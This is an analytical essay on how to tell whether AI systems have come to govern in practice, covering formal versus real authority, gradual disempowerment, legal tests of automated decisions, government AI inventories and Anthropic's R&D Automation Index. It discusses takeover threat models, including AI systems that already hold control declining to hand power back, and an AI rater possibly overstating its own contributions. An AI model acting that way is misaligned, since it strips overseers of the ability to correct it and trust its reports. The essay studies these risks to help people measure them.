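# How to tell whether AI systems have come to govern in practice: indicators and their limits

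## Who holds office, who actually decides, and what an indicator must show

De facto AI rule means that AI systems make most consequential public decisions and people can no longer readily change or reverse them, whatever the law says. A decision is consequential if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on people, or if it commits public money or force. This condition can arise without a law transferring power or a machine seizing it, because officials could keep all their legal powers while gradually handing decisions to software whose output they sign. Such a shift is hard to measure because the public record of who holds office and who signed what would look much the same whether or not it had happened.

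An invented case shows why it can be hard to tell who governs. A woman runs the approvals desk of a national benefits agency. An AI system reads each claim, weighs the evidence and drafts a decision letter with reasons, and she signs the draft or sends it back. She handles 400 letters in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If reading a claimant's file properly takes twenty minutes, she could read 24 files in full but would have no time for the other 376. The law still names her as the decision maker, and her signature is on the letters claimants receive.

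The facts so far don't settle whether she governs. If the drafts match what she would have written herself, and she could switch the system off next month without much trouble, then she governs and the system is a fast drafting tool. If she would have signed the opposite letter just as readily, and nobody at the agency remembers how to assess a claim by hand, she may not be governing.

### Formal and real authority

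In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) drew a distinction that applies to this case, between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over what is decided. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but limited control of it. The board may follow the top executives, who often simply approve whatever their divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole also note that a country's president actually controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

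Their explanation depends on who knows what. A superior and a subordinate must choose one project from several that look alike at the start. Each puts some effort into finding out what the projects would yield, and either may fail. If the superior learns the answer, she picks her own favourite and can ignore the subordinate. If only he learns it, he proposes the project he likes best. She has the right to refuse, but some of the projects are bad enough that choosing blindly would be reckless, and his favourite will tend to suit her too because their interests partly overlap. So she approves it, which gives him real authority over the choice even though she holds the formal right to decide.

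In this model, a poorly informed superior rubber-stamps because she can do no better, not because she is lazy. Telling her to be more careful won't change much while her workload stays the same. Aghion and Tirole list the circumstances that shift control to subordinates: too many matters for one superior to handle, urgency, lenient rules, a superior's reputation for leaving small matters alone, better measurement of the subordinate's performance, and a requirement that several superiors agree before any of them can intervene. The benefits officer is an extreme case of the first.

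They also find an advantage in the arrangement, since subordinates work harder on proposals they expect to be approved. In their model, even the best-designed organisation is in a sense overloaded. A gap between formal and real authority is ordinary in any large office, so an indicator that counts every such gap as evidence of AI governing would give a positive result in all of them.

Aghion and Tirole's model is about people and applies only partly to AI. Their subordinate has his own interests, such as an easier job or a better career. An AI system doesn't need such interests for the official to lose control. She loses it if she knows less about the case than the system used to write the draft, and if the draft sometimes differs from what she would have chosen with full information.

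### The two halves of the definition

AI systems govern in practice only if they settle the decisions and people cannot readily undo this. For a single decision, a workable test is whether the official would also have signed the system's draft if it had reached the opposite conclusion. If so, the system settled the decision.

Neither half of the condition is enough on its own. A tax office that lets software assess nine returns in ten has delegated a great deal, but it has surrendered little if it could go back to human assessors within a month. A forty-year-old payroll program that nobody dares to replace is close to irreversible, but it decides nothing important. The words "most" and "readily" leave room for argument, and the condition comes in degrees.

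In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take decisions back from AI. AI systems already in control would have to hand power back, and might not. People might no longer have the skill to do the work. And it would be costly and complicated to pull AI out of many decision-making structures at once. The first reason assumes that AI is already in control, so it explains why that control would last, not how it would begin. The loss of skill and the cost of removing AI can grow while everyone still believes that people are in charge, and an agency can measure both.

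### How it could happen without a visible moment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a coup, a sudden jump in AI capability or anyone planning it. The paper uses the term "gradual disempowerment" for the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in many small steps.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people act deliberately: they vote, strike, boycott, and choose what to buy. But the larger part, they think, is a by-product of these systems needing people. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. A clerk can apply a harsh rule gently and a soldier can refuse an order, and a government that antagonises too many of them stops working. Nobody has ever seen a state without this dependence, so its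 value is easy to overlook. If AI does the clerks' and soldiers' work and generates the revenue, the state no longer needs these people, and they lose much of their influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues point to a partial precedent in rentier states, which live on oil income more than on taxes and can be less attentive to their citizens.

Each decision to replace people with AI makes sense to whoever makes it. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to a competitor that doesn't. Ministries want faster and cheaper administration, and governments fear falling behind other governments. Firms and workers stop investing in a skill once it looks likely to be automated, which makes the automation more necessary by the time it arrives. We also can't rely on one part of society to correct another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money to shape its rules, and a state that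 supports its citizens out of AI revenue gains power over them that it didn't have when their taxes funded it.

For a long time, citizens would mostly notice improvements: less crime, less petty corruption, more revenue and better services. Elections would continue. Politicians would still announce decisions, but they would ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Oversight boards would still meet, though their review of one AI system might depend on another. Kulveit and colleagues call this stage relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to secure basic needs and freedoms. Boudreaux also expects little drama, and says the loss could feel like a convenience or a relief.

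All of this is argument and historical analogy. Kulveit and colleagues assume that present institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, but they don't quantify this, and they concede that for many of these systems nobody has an outside reference point for measuring alignment. The argument also depends on AI replacing people, not merely assisting them, across most of what a state does, and on every attempt to restore human influence by other means falling short. The oil-state analogy is limited because the rulers who ignore their citizens in those states are still human.

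They do say what they would measure.

| Domain | Metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, as a category separate from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; the scale of AI spending that nobody supervises; the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries |
| Culture | The proportion of widely consumed content that people, as against AI, mainly create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; changes in how culture passes from person to person; tests of AI's ability to move people emotionally, persuade them or invent ideologies |
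| Politics | The complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policy formation and the security services; how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes |

They add that researchers should watch how changes in one domain feed another, for instance through AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation.

Labour's share of GDP in the United States has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a sustained fall would stand out, although it would not show who was making public decisions. Most of the political indicators are topics more than quantities. Measuring the role of AI in policy formation requires first deciding what to count, and out of what total. Legislative complexity is easier to count, but legislatures wrote unreadable statutes long before AI, so complexity alone would not show AI's influence.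 The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is the indicator closest to whether people can still reverse changes, and it is probably the hardest to define.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the view that AI escapes ordinary institutional limits. They expect its transformative effects to take decades and control to remain mainly with people and organisations. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they class AI with electricity, the car and the internet, so "normal" does not mean trivial.

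Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from what it changes. For a model to have its effect, someone has to build a product around it, users have to learn the product, and organisations, and often laws, have to adapt. Each stage limits how fast change can happen and gives people a chance to shape the result. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so a better model does not remove them.

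Narayanan and Kapoor's most useful example for anyone building indicators is medical. An American Medical Association survey found that a majority of doctors used AI, but that majority included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all limited how that second opinion could affect the patient. These percentages are now old, but a usage figure can still combine transcription and diagnosis in a single total. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point about access. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

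In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued again in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy slowly. They reported that Derek Thompson accepts this half of their thesis, citing average GDP growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in jobs that had looked vulnerable, but remains much more worried about AI's risks. Those statistics are evidence about the labour market but hardly about government, since an agency could hand all its decisions to AI without visibly changing GDP or unemployment.

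This refutes the common inference that AI governs wherever it is heavily used. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a process that is slow by definition. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that gradual early effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The disagreement is therefore about whether the chances to intervene will still exist after AI has spread through an institution, not about how fast it spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of slow adoption is an air traffic control service stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology despite enormous costs. That example supports both sides, because an institution that takes decades to adopt a system may also take decades to get rid of it.

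The two camps may even partly agree about how much AI will decide. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most or all of their big decisions. If that second-hand account is fair, AI would decide a great deal even in the normal future, which would count as normal because executives could stop deferring. Narayanan and Kapoor also want much better measurement of the present, because people who disagree about AI's future also disagree about observable facts.

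### What an indicator is, and how it fails

An indicator is a measurable quantity that serves as evidence for something nobody can observe directly. Nobody can see real authority the way they can see a signature, but they can measure how often an official rejects a draft and how long she spends on it.

An indicator measured at a single date gives a level. Suppose approvers at an agency rejected 3% of AI drafts last year. We can learn very little from that figure alone, since the drafts may be excellent or the approvers inattentive. If the rate was 12% three years ago and 7% the year after, the decline is a trend that needs explaining, though it could still reflect either better drafts or less attention. Boudreaux emphasizes trends because each delegation can make sense on its own while thousands of them add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding. He would track overrides,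 the time people have to decide, and the range of matters that a single AI system handles.

Trends can mislead too. Whenever an agency changes its definitions or replaces one system with another, the figures from before and after the change aren't comparable. A flat trend can also be falsely reassuring, since AI may have settled 95% of an agency's decisions both last year and this year.

An indicator raises a false alarm when it signals a condition that is absent. The survey of doctors would do that if someone read it as a measure of surrendered judgement. A missed detection occurs when the condition is present but the indicator doesn't show it. For example, Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a judge can consult an AI system while drafting an opinion and may have no duty to disclose it. A count of declared uses could therefore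 stay near zero however often judges used AI.

A hypothetical example shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose a country has 200 agencies, and in 10 of them AI settles most decisions in ways that are hard to reverse. An indicator that flags 8 of those 10, and wrongly flags one in ten of the other 190, raises 27 alarms, of which 19 are false. A stricter indicator that flags 5 of the 10, and only one in fifty of the rest, raises about 9 alarms. More than half of these are correct, but the indicator misses 5 of the 10 agencies instead of 2.

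Which setting is better depends on how harmful each mistake is. If the loss of control could become permanent, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, a missed detection is much worse than a false alarm, and a government should tolerate many false alarms. This holds only if an alarm leads to something mild, such as an inspection. If every alarm led to a ban, Kapoor and Narayanan's objections to extraordinary intervention would apply, namely that it restricts activity before any harm has appeared, burdens people who caused none, and tends to bypass ordinary lawmaking.

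Researchers can't estimate these error rates from experience, because there is no confirmed case of de facto AI rule to test an indicator on. They have to test individual parts instead, for example by checking whether approvers catch a planted error.

### Rule by AI, or by whoever controls it

Even if an indicator correctly shows that software settles most of an agency's decisions, people may still be ruling through the software. Schneier and Sanders describe AI at work in all three branches of government. A Colombian judge used it to help make a ruling in 2023, and that year a city council in Brazil passed a local law that AI had written in full. By the end of 2024, a fifth of state-level legislative staff in the United States reported using it. Schneier and Sanders conclude that people are already being governed *with* AI, but will not be fully governed *by* it anytime soon.

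Their account of American health insurance shows the difference. Private insurers use algorithms to approve and deny care, including for people on Medicare, the public programme mainly for older Americans. A new federal scheme pays vendors that use AI to quickly reject treatment requests considered wasteful. Officials chose this policy and wrote the payment terms, and AI applies the policy, though a patient who loses a treatment this way may feel that a machine rules her life. The same technology could approve necessary care as fast as possible if the people in charge wanted that.

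These situations differ in who can change the results. AI makes the same number of decisions in all of them, so counting its decisions cannot tell them apart. Suppose an elected government orders a benefits system to become more generous, and nothing changes. If the vendor's executives could make the change by instructing their engineers, the vendor rules, or at least holds a veto. If no one could make it within a reasonable time, the description "AI rule" begins to fit. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the debate often focuses on AI concentrating power in a few human hands, and argue that power could also pass to AI systems at the expense of people generally. The line between the two can blur, since a vendor's executives may come to rely on AI for their own decisions. They may feel identical to citizens, but the remedies differ. A legislature can break up a firm or cancel its contract,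 but neither step helps much if nobody is left who can do the work.

### The candidate indicators

Seven quantities are worth testing. Some bear on whether AI settles decisions, and others on whether people could take those decisions back. A composite index that merges several quantities into one score is attractive because it can cover both questions.

- The AI share is the proportion of consequential decisions that AI makes or drafts, counted singly or weighted by their stakes.
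- The override rate is the proportion of AI recommendations that a human approver rejects or materially changes.
- The detection rate is the proportion of wrong AI outputs that the approver catches, which an agency can estimate with a planted-error test, mixing known wrong recommendations in among real ones.
- Agenda control is power over which options and facts reach the person who decides, and in RAND's model it is the subtlest way for AI to erode human control.
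- Substitution time is how long a service needs to replace an AI system and return to acceptable performance.
- Retained capacity is the share of required work that staff could do to an acceptable standard with the AI switched off.
- The steering response is how far and how fast outcomes change after people with formal authority order a change.

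## The share of consequential decisions made or drafted by AI

The AI share is harder to measure than it looks, although it seems the simplest of the seven indicators. An agency divides the number of consequential decisions that AI made or drafted in a year by its total number of consequential decisions that year. For the first count, someone has to decide what "made by AI" means when software and staff each do part of the work. The agency also needs a complete count of its consequential decisions, including those in which AI played no part.

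### The stages of a decision

Stopping someone's benefit takes several steps. Something prompts the agency to look at the claim. Someone gathers the facts, drafts a letter, recommends an outcome and decides. The payment system carries out the decision, and if the claimant complains, someone reviews it. AI can do any of these steps while people do the rest.

Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example considers stopping 1,000 claims in a year, and its records show how often AI did each step.

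| Stage | What AI does | Cases out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the matter | Flags the claim for a check | 1,000 |
| Gathering facts | Collects and summarises bank, tax and address records | 900 |
| Drafting | Writes the letter and its reasons | 800 |
| Recommending | Proposes stopping or continuing the benefit | 600 |
| Deciding | Settles the outcome without anyone's approval | 50 |
| Carrying out | Changes the payment record | 950 |
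| Reviewing | Answers the claimant's first complaint | 200 |

The minister can truthfully tell parliament that AI makes 5% of these decisions, and a campaigner can truthfully reply that AI is involved in all of them. The AI share as defined here counts decisions that AI makes or drafts, which gives 80%. But in 200 of the 800 drafts, an official had already chosen the outcome and the system only wrote it up, which is closer to clerical work than to deciding. An agency can avoid most of this confusion by publishing a separate share for each stage, though the result is harder to quote than a single number.

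The first row hides a further problem. A claim that the system never flags is not among the 1,000, so the table contains no trace of the cases that AI effectively decided to leave alone. If the system systematically overlooks one kind of fraud, nobody will find a decision to that effect in the files. The agency can partly correct for this by drawing a random sample from all its claims, flagged or not, and asking what an official would have done with each. (AI can also shape a decision by selecting the options an official sees, which is a matter of agenda control.)

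### Four legal tests of who decided

Courts and lawmakers have also had to determine whether a person or a machine made a decision, because some legal rights depend on the answer. Four of their tests can serve as coding rules, which are instructions precise enough that two people reading the same file would usually classify it the same way.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU Court of Justice interpreted it in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court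 that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no way to learn how the score was calculated, because the agency could claim to have decided nothing and the bank would not know.

The SCHUFA ruling is attractive as a coding rule because a researcher can apply it with only a list of scores and the outcomes that followed. But the Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly". A high rate of agreement also doesn't show that a bank relied on the scores, because a careful bank that independently checked accurate scores would agree with them nearly every time.

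Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom its systems had flagged for fraud, and said that members of a specialist team had reviewed the cases first. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. Uber had to prove the human involvement it claimed. A coder measuring AI's share of decisions could apply the same rule and classify a decision as AI's unless the agency can produce evidence, beyond a signature, that somebody did real work on it.

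The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling (automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). Ministers may also make regulations declaring that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. If an indicator uses this test, a new regulation could sharply lower the measured AI share even if officials work as before.

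The American test comes from memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which Vought, the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), addressed to all federal agencies. It classes AI as "high-impact", with or without human oversight, when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Vought also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact if AI is a principal basis for them, including deciding who gets benefits, assessing the risk of parole, and diagnosing patients. His account of AI risk covers systems that inform a decision, systems that partly or fully automate it, and even a system that "silently declines to take an action", as with the unflagged claim.

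Two officers show how much the choice of test matters. The first is the approvals officer from the earlier example, with 72 seconds for each letter, and she almost never changes one. The second handles 24 claims a day, reads each file for twenty minutes before opening the draft, and rewrites a third of the drafts. A plausible coding would be:

| Test | What the coder looks for | First officer | Second officer |
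|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | Whether outcomes closely follow the AI output | AI | Unclear |
| Uber drivers | Evidence that the review was more than symbolic | AI | Human |
| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful human involvement | AI, probably | Human |
| M-25-21 | Whether the output is a principal basis | AI | AI, probably |

All four tests give the same result for the first officer. They give different results for the second because the American test depends on what went into the decision, while the Uber and UK tests depend on what the human did with it. To detect de facto AI rule, it makes sense to code every decision under both the broad American test and the narrower British one, and to publish both shares. In decisions that meet only the American test, AI supplied much of the basis, and whether it in effect made the decision depends on how well a person checked its work. If there are many such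 decisions, the agency should find out whether its approvers do check.

### Counting decisions and weighing them

Once a coding rule is in place, the formula is short. Number the decisions from 1 to $N$. Let $a_i$ be 1 if AI made or drafted decision $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ be a weight for how much is at stake in it. Then

$$\text{count share} = \frac{\sum a_i}{N}, \qquad \text{weighted share} = \frac{\sum w_i a_i}{\sum w_i}.$$

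An agency might make 100,000 routine renewals and 1,000 benefit terminations a year. If it gives each renewal a weight of 1 and each termination a weight of 100, terminations make up half of the total weight of 200,000.

In the first scenario, AI decides 90,000 renewals and 50 terminations, or 89% of the 101,000 decisions. The weighted share, which counts each termination as 100 renewals, is 95,000 out of 200,000, or 47.5%. In the second scenario, AI decides only 10,000 renewals but 900 terminations, so the count share drops to 11% while the weighted share rises to 50%. If the agency moved from the first scenario to the second, a report based only on count shares would conclude that it had taken most of its work back from AI, even though AI's share of terminations, the decisions that can cost people their income, had risen from 5% to 90%.

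The weighted figures, 47.5% and 50%, happen to be close because the weight is set at 100. Other weights give quite different results.

| Weight of a termination | Weighted share, first scenario | Weighted share, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 11% |
| 50 | 62% | 37% |
| 100 | 47.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 83% |

The two scenarios tie at a weight of about 94. The first agency has handed over more at lower weights, and the second has at higher ones. The data can't show whether losing a benefit is 50 or 1,000 times as serious as having one renewed. People can estimate this from how much money is involved, how long an error lasts before someone corrects it, and whether the claimant can pay the rent meanwhile, but they will end up with a range. An agency that picks the weights after seeing the results can choose ones that give the answer it wants, so someone outside the agency should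 set them beforehand. The total should always be published with the breakdown by type of decision, because a reader who can see "10% of renewals, 90% of terminations" has little need for the weighted share.

An agency can also change the number of decisions without changing what it does, and weights don't fix this. Suppose that in the second scenario the agency replaces the 10,000 yearly renewals that AI handles with monthly checks. These count as 120,000 decisions, so the count share jumps from 11% to 57%. Comparing the share fairly over time requires a fixed unit, such as one claimant's entitlement over one year, however many steps the software takes to settle it.

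Some decisions also determine others. If a minister sets an income limit and AI applies it to 100,000 claims, this counts as 100,000 decisions by AI and one by the minister, even though changing the minister's decision would change all the others. AI can therefore have a high share of individual case decisions while people rule through software, as in the American insurance schemes that Schneier and Sanders describe. It would be more alarming if AI had also drafted the income limit. Rule-making and case decisions need separate shares, because in a combined total, any weight large enough to reflect the importance of the rule would leave everything else with almost no effect.

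An agency can estimate AI's share of decisions without reading every file, provided it samples each type of decision separately. A random sample of 400 of the 101,000 decisions would include about four terminations, too few to estimate AI's share of them. With separate random samples of 200 renewals and 200 terminations, the agency could estimate each share to within about seven percentage points.

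### What governments have counted so far

No government has published an AI share in this sense, as far as is known. What exists are pieces of one.

The hardest figure to find is the denominator, the total number of consequential decisions. The best attempt at it is *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, an Alan Turing Institute study by Straub, Hashem and colleagues, which estimated that UK central government handles about a billion transactions with the public each year through some 400 services. Roughly 143 million of these are complex but repetitive, and may require an official to go through documents, confirm an identity or judge eligibility.

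No official public list of services existed, so Straub and colleagues took 377 from a list that civil servants maintain themselves. They found transaction volumes for only 118 of these, partly because the government's platform for publishing such figures stopped after 2017. They estimated the rest with a statistical model, using the type of service and the number of visits to its web page. The model fits the known cases fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation, but they call the modelled figures rough estimates. The study also leaves out local government and the National Health Service, which make many of the decisions people would consider consequential.

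If AI drafted ten million decisions a year, that would be 7% of the complex transactions but only 1% of all transactions. The 143 million complex transactions are the better denominator, but they still don't match the set of consequential decisions. Many have trivial stakes, and a list of services that people apply for may miss decisions that the state initiates, such as a tax investigation. Straub and colleagues also rate 84% of the complex transactions as highly automatable. That figure describes what software might do with such tasks, so it can't be used as the share that AI handles today.

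The United States has better records of its AI systems than of the decisions they affect. Federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year, and Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the latest total as 3,611. Agencies classed 445 of these (12%) as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The share of high-impact decisions that use AI can't be calculated from this inventory, because one entry may be a system that affects millions of claims or a pilot that three people are trying out.

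Many entries do not touch any decisions yet. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction of the official file, lists 1,479 of the 3,611 uses as pre-deployment, 440 as pilots, 1,040 as deployed and 314 as retired, which leaves 338 without one of those labels. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 deployed and piloted uses, exactly 338 more than the reconstruction does, so its count seems to include the unlabelled entries. Only 56 of the 3,611 uses fall under benefits processing.

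The inventory also leaves out much of the AI use in the most serious decisions. It largely omits the use of force, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that it also omits whatever the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, did with AI. And under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies can cover common commercial tools with a yearly certificate instead of listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. The inventory may therefore not list an official's use of an ordinary AI office assistant to draft letters.

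The growth rate is uncertain. Government Executive reports a 105% rise from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings reports a 69% rise, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,140. Some of the rise reflects clearer reporting instructions. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that agencies were probably both using more AI and reporting it better. She also cited NASA, whose inventory grew enormously.

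Changing a definition can move an indicator, as happened with the high-impact category between 2024 and 2025. Under the Biden administration, agencies had to flag uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, and 351 uses qualified, 16.5% of the total. After the test changed to whether the AI formed "the principal basis" for a decision, the number rose to 445 but the share fell to 12.3%. Brookings matched more than a thousand uses across the two years by agency and name. Among those flagged in 2024, 175 kept the designation and 32 lost it. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the use did not meet the "principal basis" test.

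The phrase in Vought's memorandum, though, is "a principal basis". A decision can have several principal bases, but an agency that reads the phrase as "the principal basis" can drop any system whose output an official combines with something else. The 32 downgraded uses include machine learning that sorts threats arriving at FBI field offices. Such a system may never decide anything about a suspect, but it affects which threats an agent looks at first. A test about the basis of decisions tends not to cover this earlier stage, when matters are raised for attention.

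*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimated that by late 2024 language models had written or modified nearly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases. The method compares how often certain words occur in a large collection of texts with how often people and language models use them, then estimates the mix of human and AI writing that fits best. It gives a proportion for the whole collection and cannot reliably identify which documents AI wrote. Applied to benefit letters or planning decisions, it could reveal undeclared AI drafting and so provide a useful check on self-reported figures. However, the estimate is now old, and press releases are not consequential decisions. The method will probably also become less accurate as people pick up the vocabulary of language models.

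The United Arab Emirates has set the most ambitious public target. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that within two years half of the federal government's sectors and services would move to "Agentic AI for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of actions on their own, rather than only answering questions. A month later the government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, the Dubai Media Office reported.

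The announcement does not make clear what the 50% is a share of. It refers variously to sectors, services and operations, and gives no method for counting them. A government with ten services, one of which handles 90% of all cases, could reach 50% of services by converting five small ones that together handle 5% of cases. If it converted only the large one, it would report 10%. The announcement also describes the AI both as making decisions autonomously and as a partner that supports them, which are different rows of the table of stages.

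Incentives also bias how officials report the use of AI. Dubai Media Office reports that the government will judge ministers and directors partly on how quickly they adopt the new systems, which gives them good reason to count a chatbot as a converted service. Officials in a country where the public fears AI have the opposite incentive, to describe the same chatbot as a drafting aid. A comparison of AI shares between the two countries would mostly reflect these incentives.

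### A working scale for who leads

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published the fullest attempt to measure who leads a body of work, a prototype "R&D Automation Index" that covers the company's own AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index sorts this work by a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 to AL5. The table shows what the main levels might mean at a benefits agency.

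| Level | AI's role in the index | Possible equivalent at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | An official assesses the claim by hand |
| AL3 | Collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction | An official directs the analysis and edits the draft heavily |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises | The system assesses the claim and writes the letter, and an official signs |
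| AL5 | Finds the problem, works out what to do, tests a solution and deploys it with no human involved | The system opens the case, decides it and stops the payment |

By August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4. None had reached AL5. The 90% includes the 26%, so AI collaborated on roughly two-thirds of the work without leading it. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 90% only as work in which Claude collaborates, so readers could mistake the two percentages for separate categories, which would add up to more than 100%.

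Unlike government inventories, the index measures AI involvement as a share of all Anthropic's AI R&D, distinguishes degrees of involvement, and would show a trend if Anthropic repeats it as planned. It draws on records of the work, such as Slack messages, so it doesn't rely on staff to remember what they did.

It also has an obvious weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so Claude was in effect judging from the company's records how much of the work Claude had led. If its ratings overstate its contributions or miss the thinking people do away from the keyboard, the same kind of error will recur across thousands of records, and a larger sample won't average it out. If a developer also updates the rating model between two measurements, part of any trend may come from the new rater. A fairly inexpensive remedy would be for people outside the company to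 rate a few hundred of the same records without seeing the model's answers, and for the company to publish how often the two sets of ratings agree.

Asking staff would not obviously give a better estimate. An Anthropic risk report from February relied partly on a survey of employees about their use of the models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the survey's small sample, how it framed and divided up the questions, and earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

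The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. Employees using the most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were improving at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The two figures measure different things and could both be right, since faster individual work may not speed up the whole process when the next stage is slow. But a researcher who had only the first figure would form a very different impression of how much difference AI had made. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish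 about the acceleration.

METR found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from using AI as a research assistant. This is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work under the definition of AL4, because "leads" in this index describes who carries a task through, not who decided that it was worth doing. Someone who writes a one-line prompt has chosen the question, even if the AI does everything afterwards. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of tasks in AI research, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves, and suggests sorting records of AI use into categories such as writing the code for an experiment and deciding which experiment to run next. An AI that led a quarter of the coding would have very different implications for who is in charge than one that led a quarter of the decisions about what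 to run. A benefits agency could likewise separate summarising a medical report from judging whether the claimant is fit to work.

The disclosure also shows that a raw count of AI decisions could be badly misleading. Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August, Mint reports. UK central government handles about that many transactions in a year, but most of the agent decisions are presumably tiny steps, far less consequential than issuing a passport or paying a pension. Review was also largely automatic. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of these reached a person.

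The AL scale would fit a government department with little change, but it wouldn't distinguish between the two officers described earlier at the point that matters most. AL4 requires only that a human supervises, and both the officer who signs a letter every 72 seconds and a colleague who checks the evidence behind every letter would formally meet that requirement.

### Whether adoption figures measure the wrong thing

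In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, David Krueger, an AI researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that many proposed metrics don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. His objection applies to everything in this section so far. If everyone used AI to write all their code, he points out, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, and many would see the AI as doing valuable work for them.

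The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude produced more code. This can be read as good news, because a queue for review means that people are still reviewing, or as a warning sign, because a company in a race has every reason to shorten the queue. The 80% figure doesn't show which reading is right. That depends on what the reviewers catch and whether the company waits for them.

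So the objection is correct about what a high AI share can show. Krueger suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job. He also suggests looking for signs of disempowerment, such as people reporting it themselves, rubber-stamping what the AI proposes, or becoming less able to predict important features of how a system behaves. He mentions formal definitions of power, which roughly measure how wide a range of outcomes someone could bring about from their position, but he sees a gap in them, because someone holding a remote control for the universe with unlabelled buttons could in principle do anything without being particularly empowered.

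The point about prediction is the easiest to measure. Before opening the AI's draft, the official reads a short description of the case and writes down what she expects the system to conclude. If she is usually right, she at least understands what she is delegating. But if the system approves 95% of claims, anyone can be right 95% of the time by always predicting approval, so the agency has to check how well she predicts the refusals.

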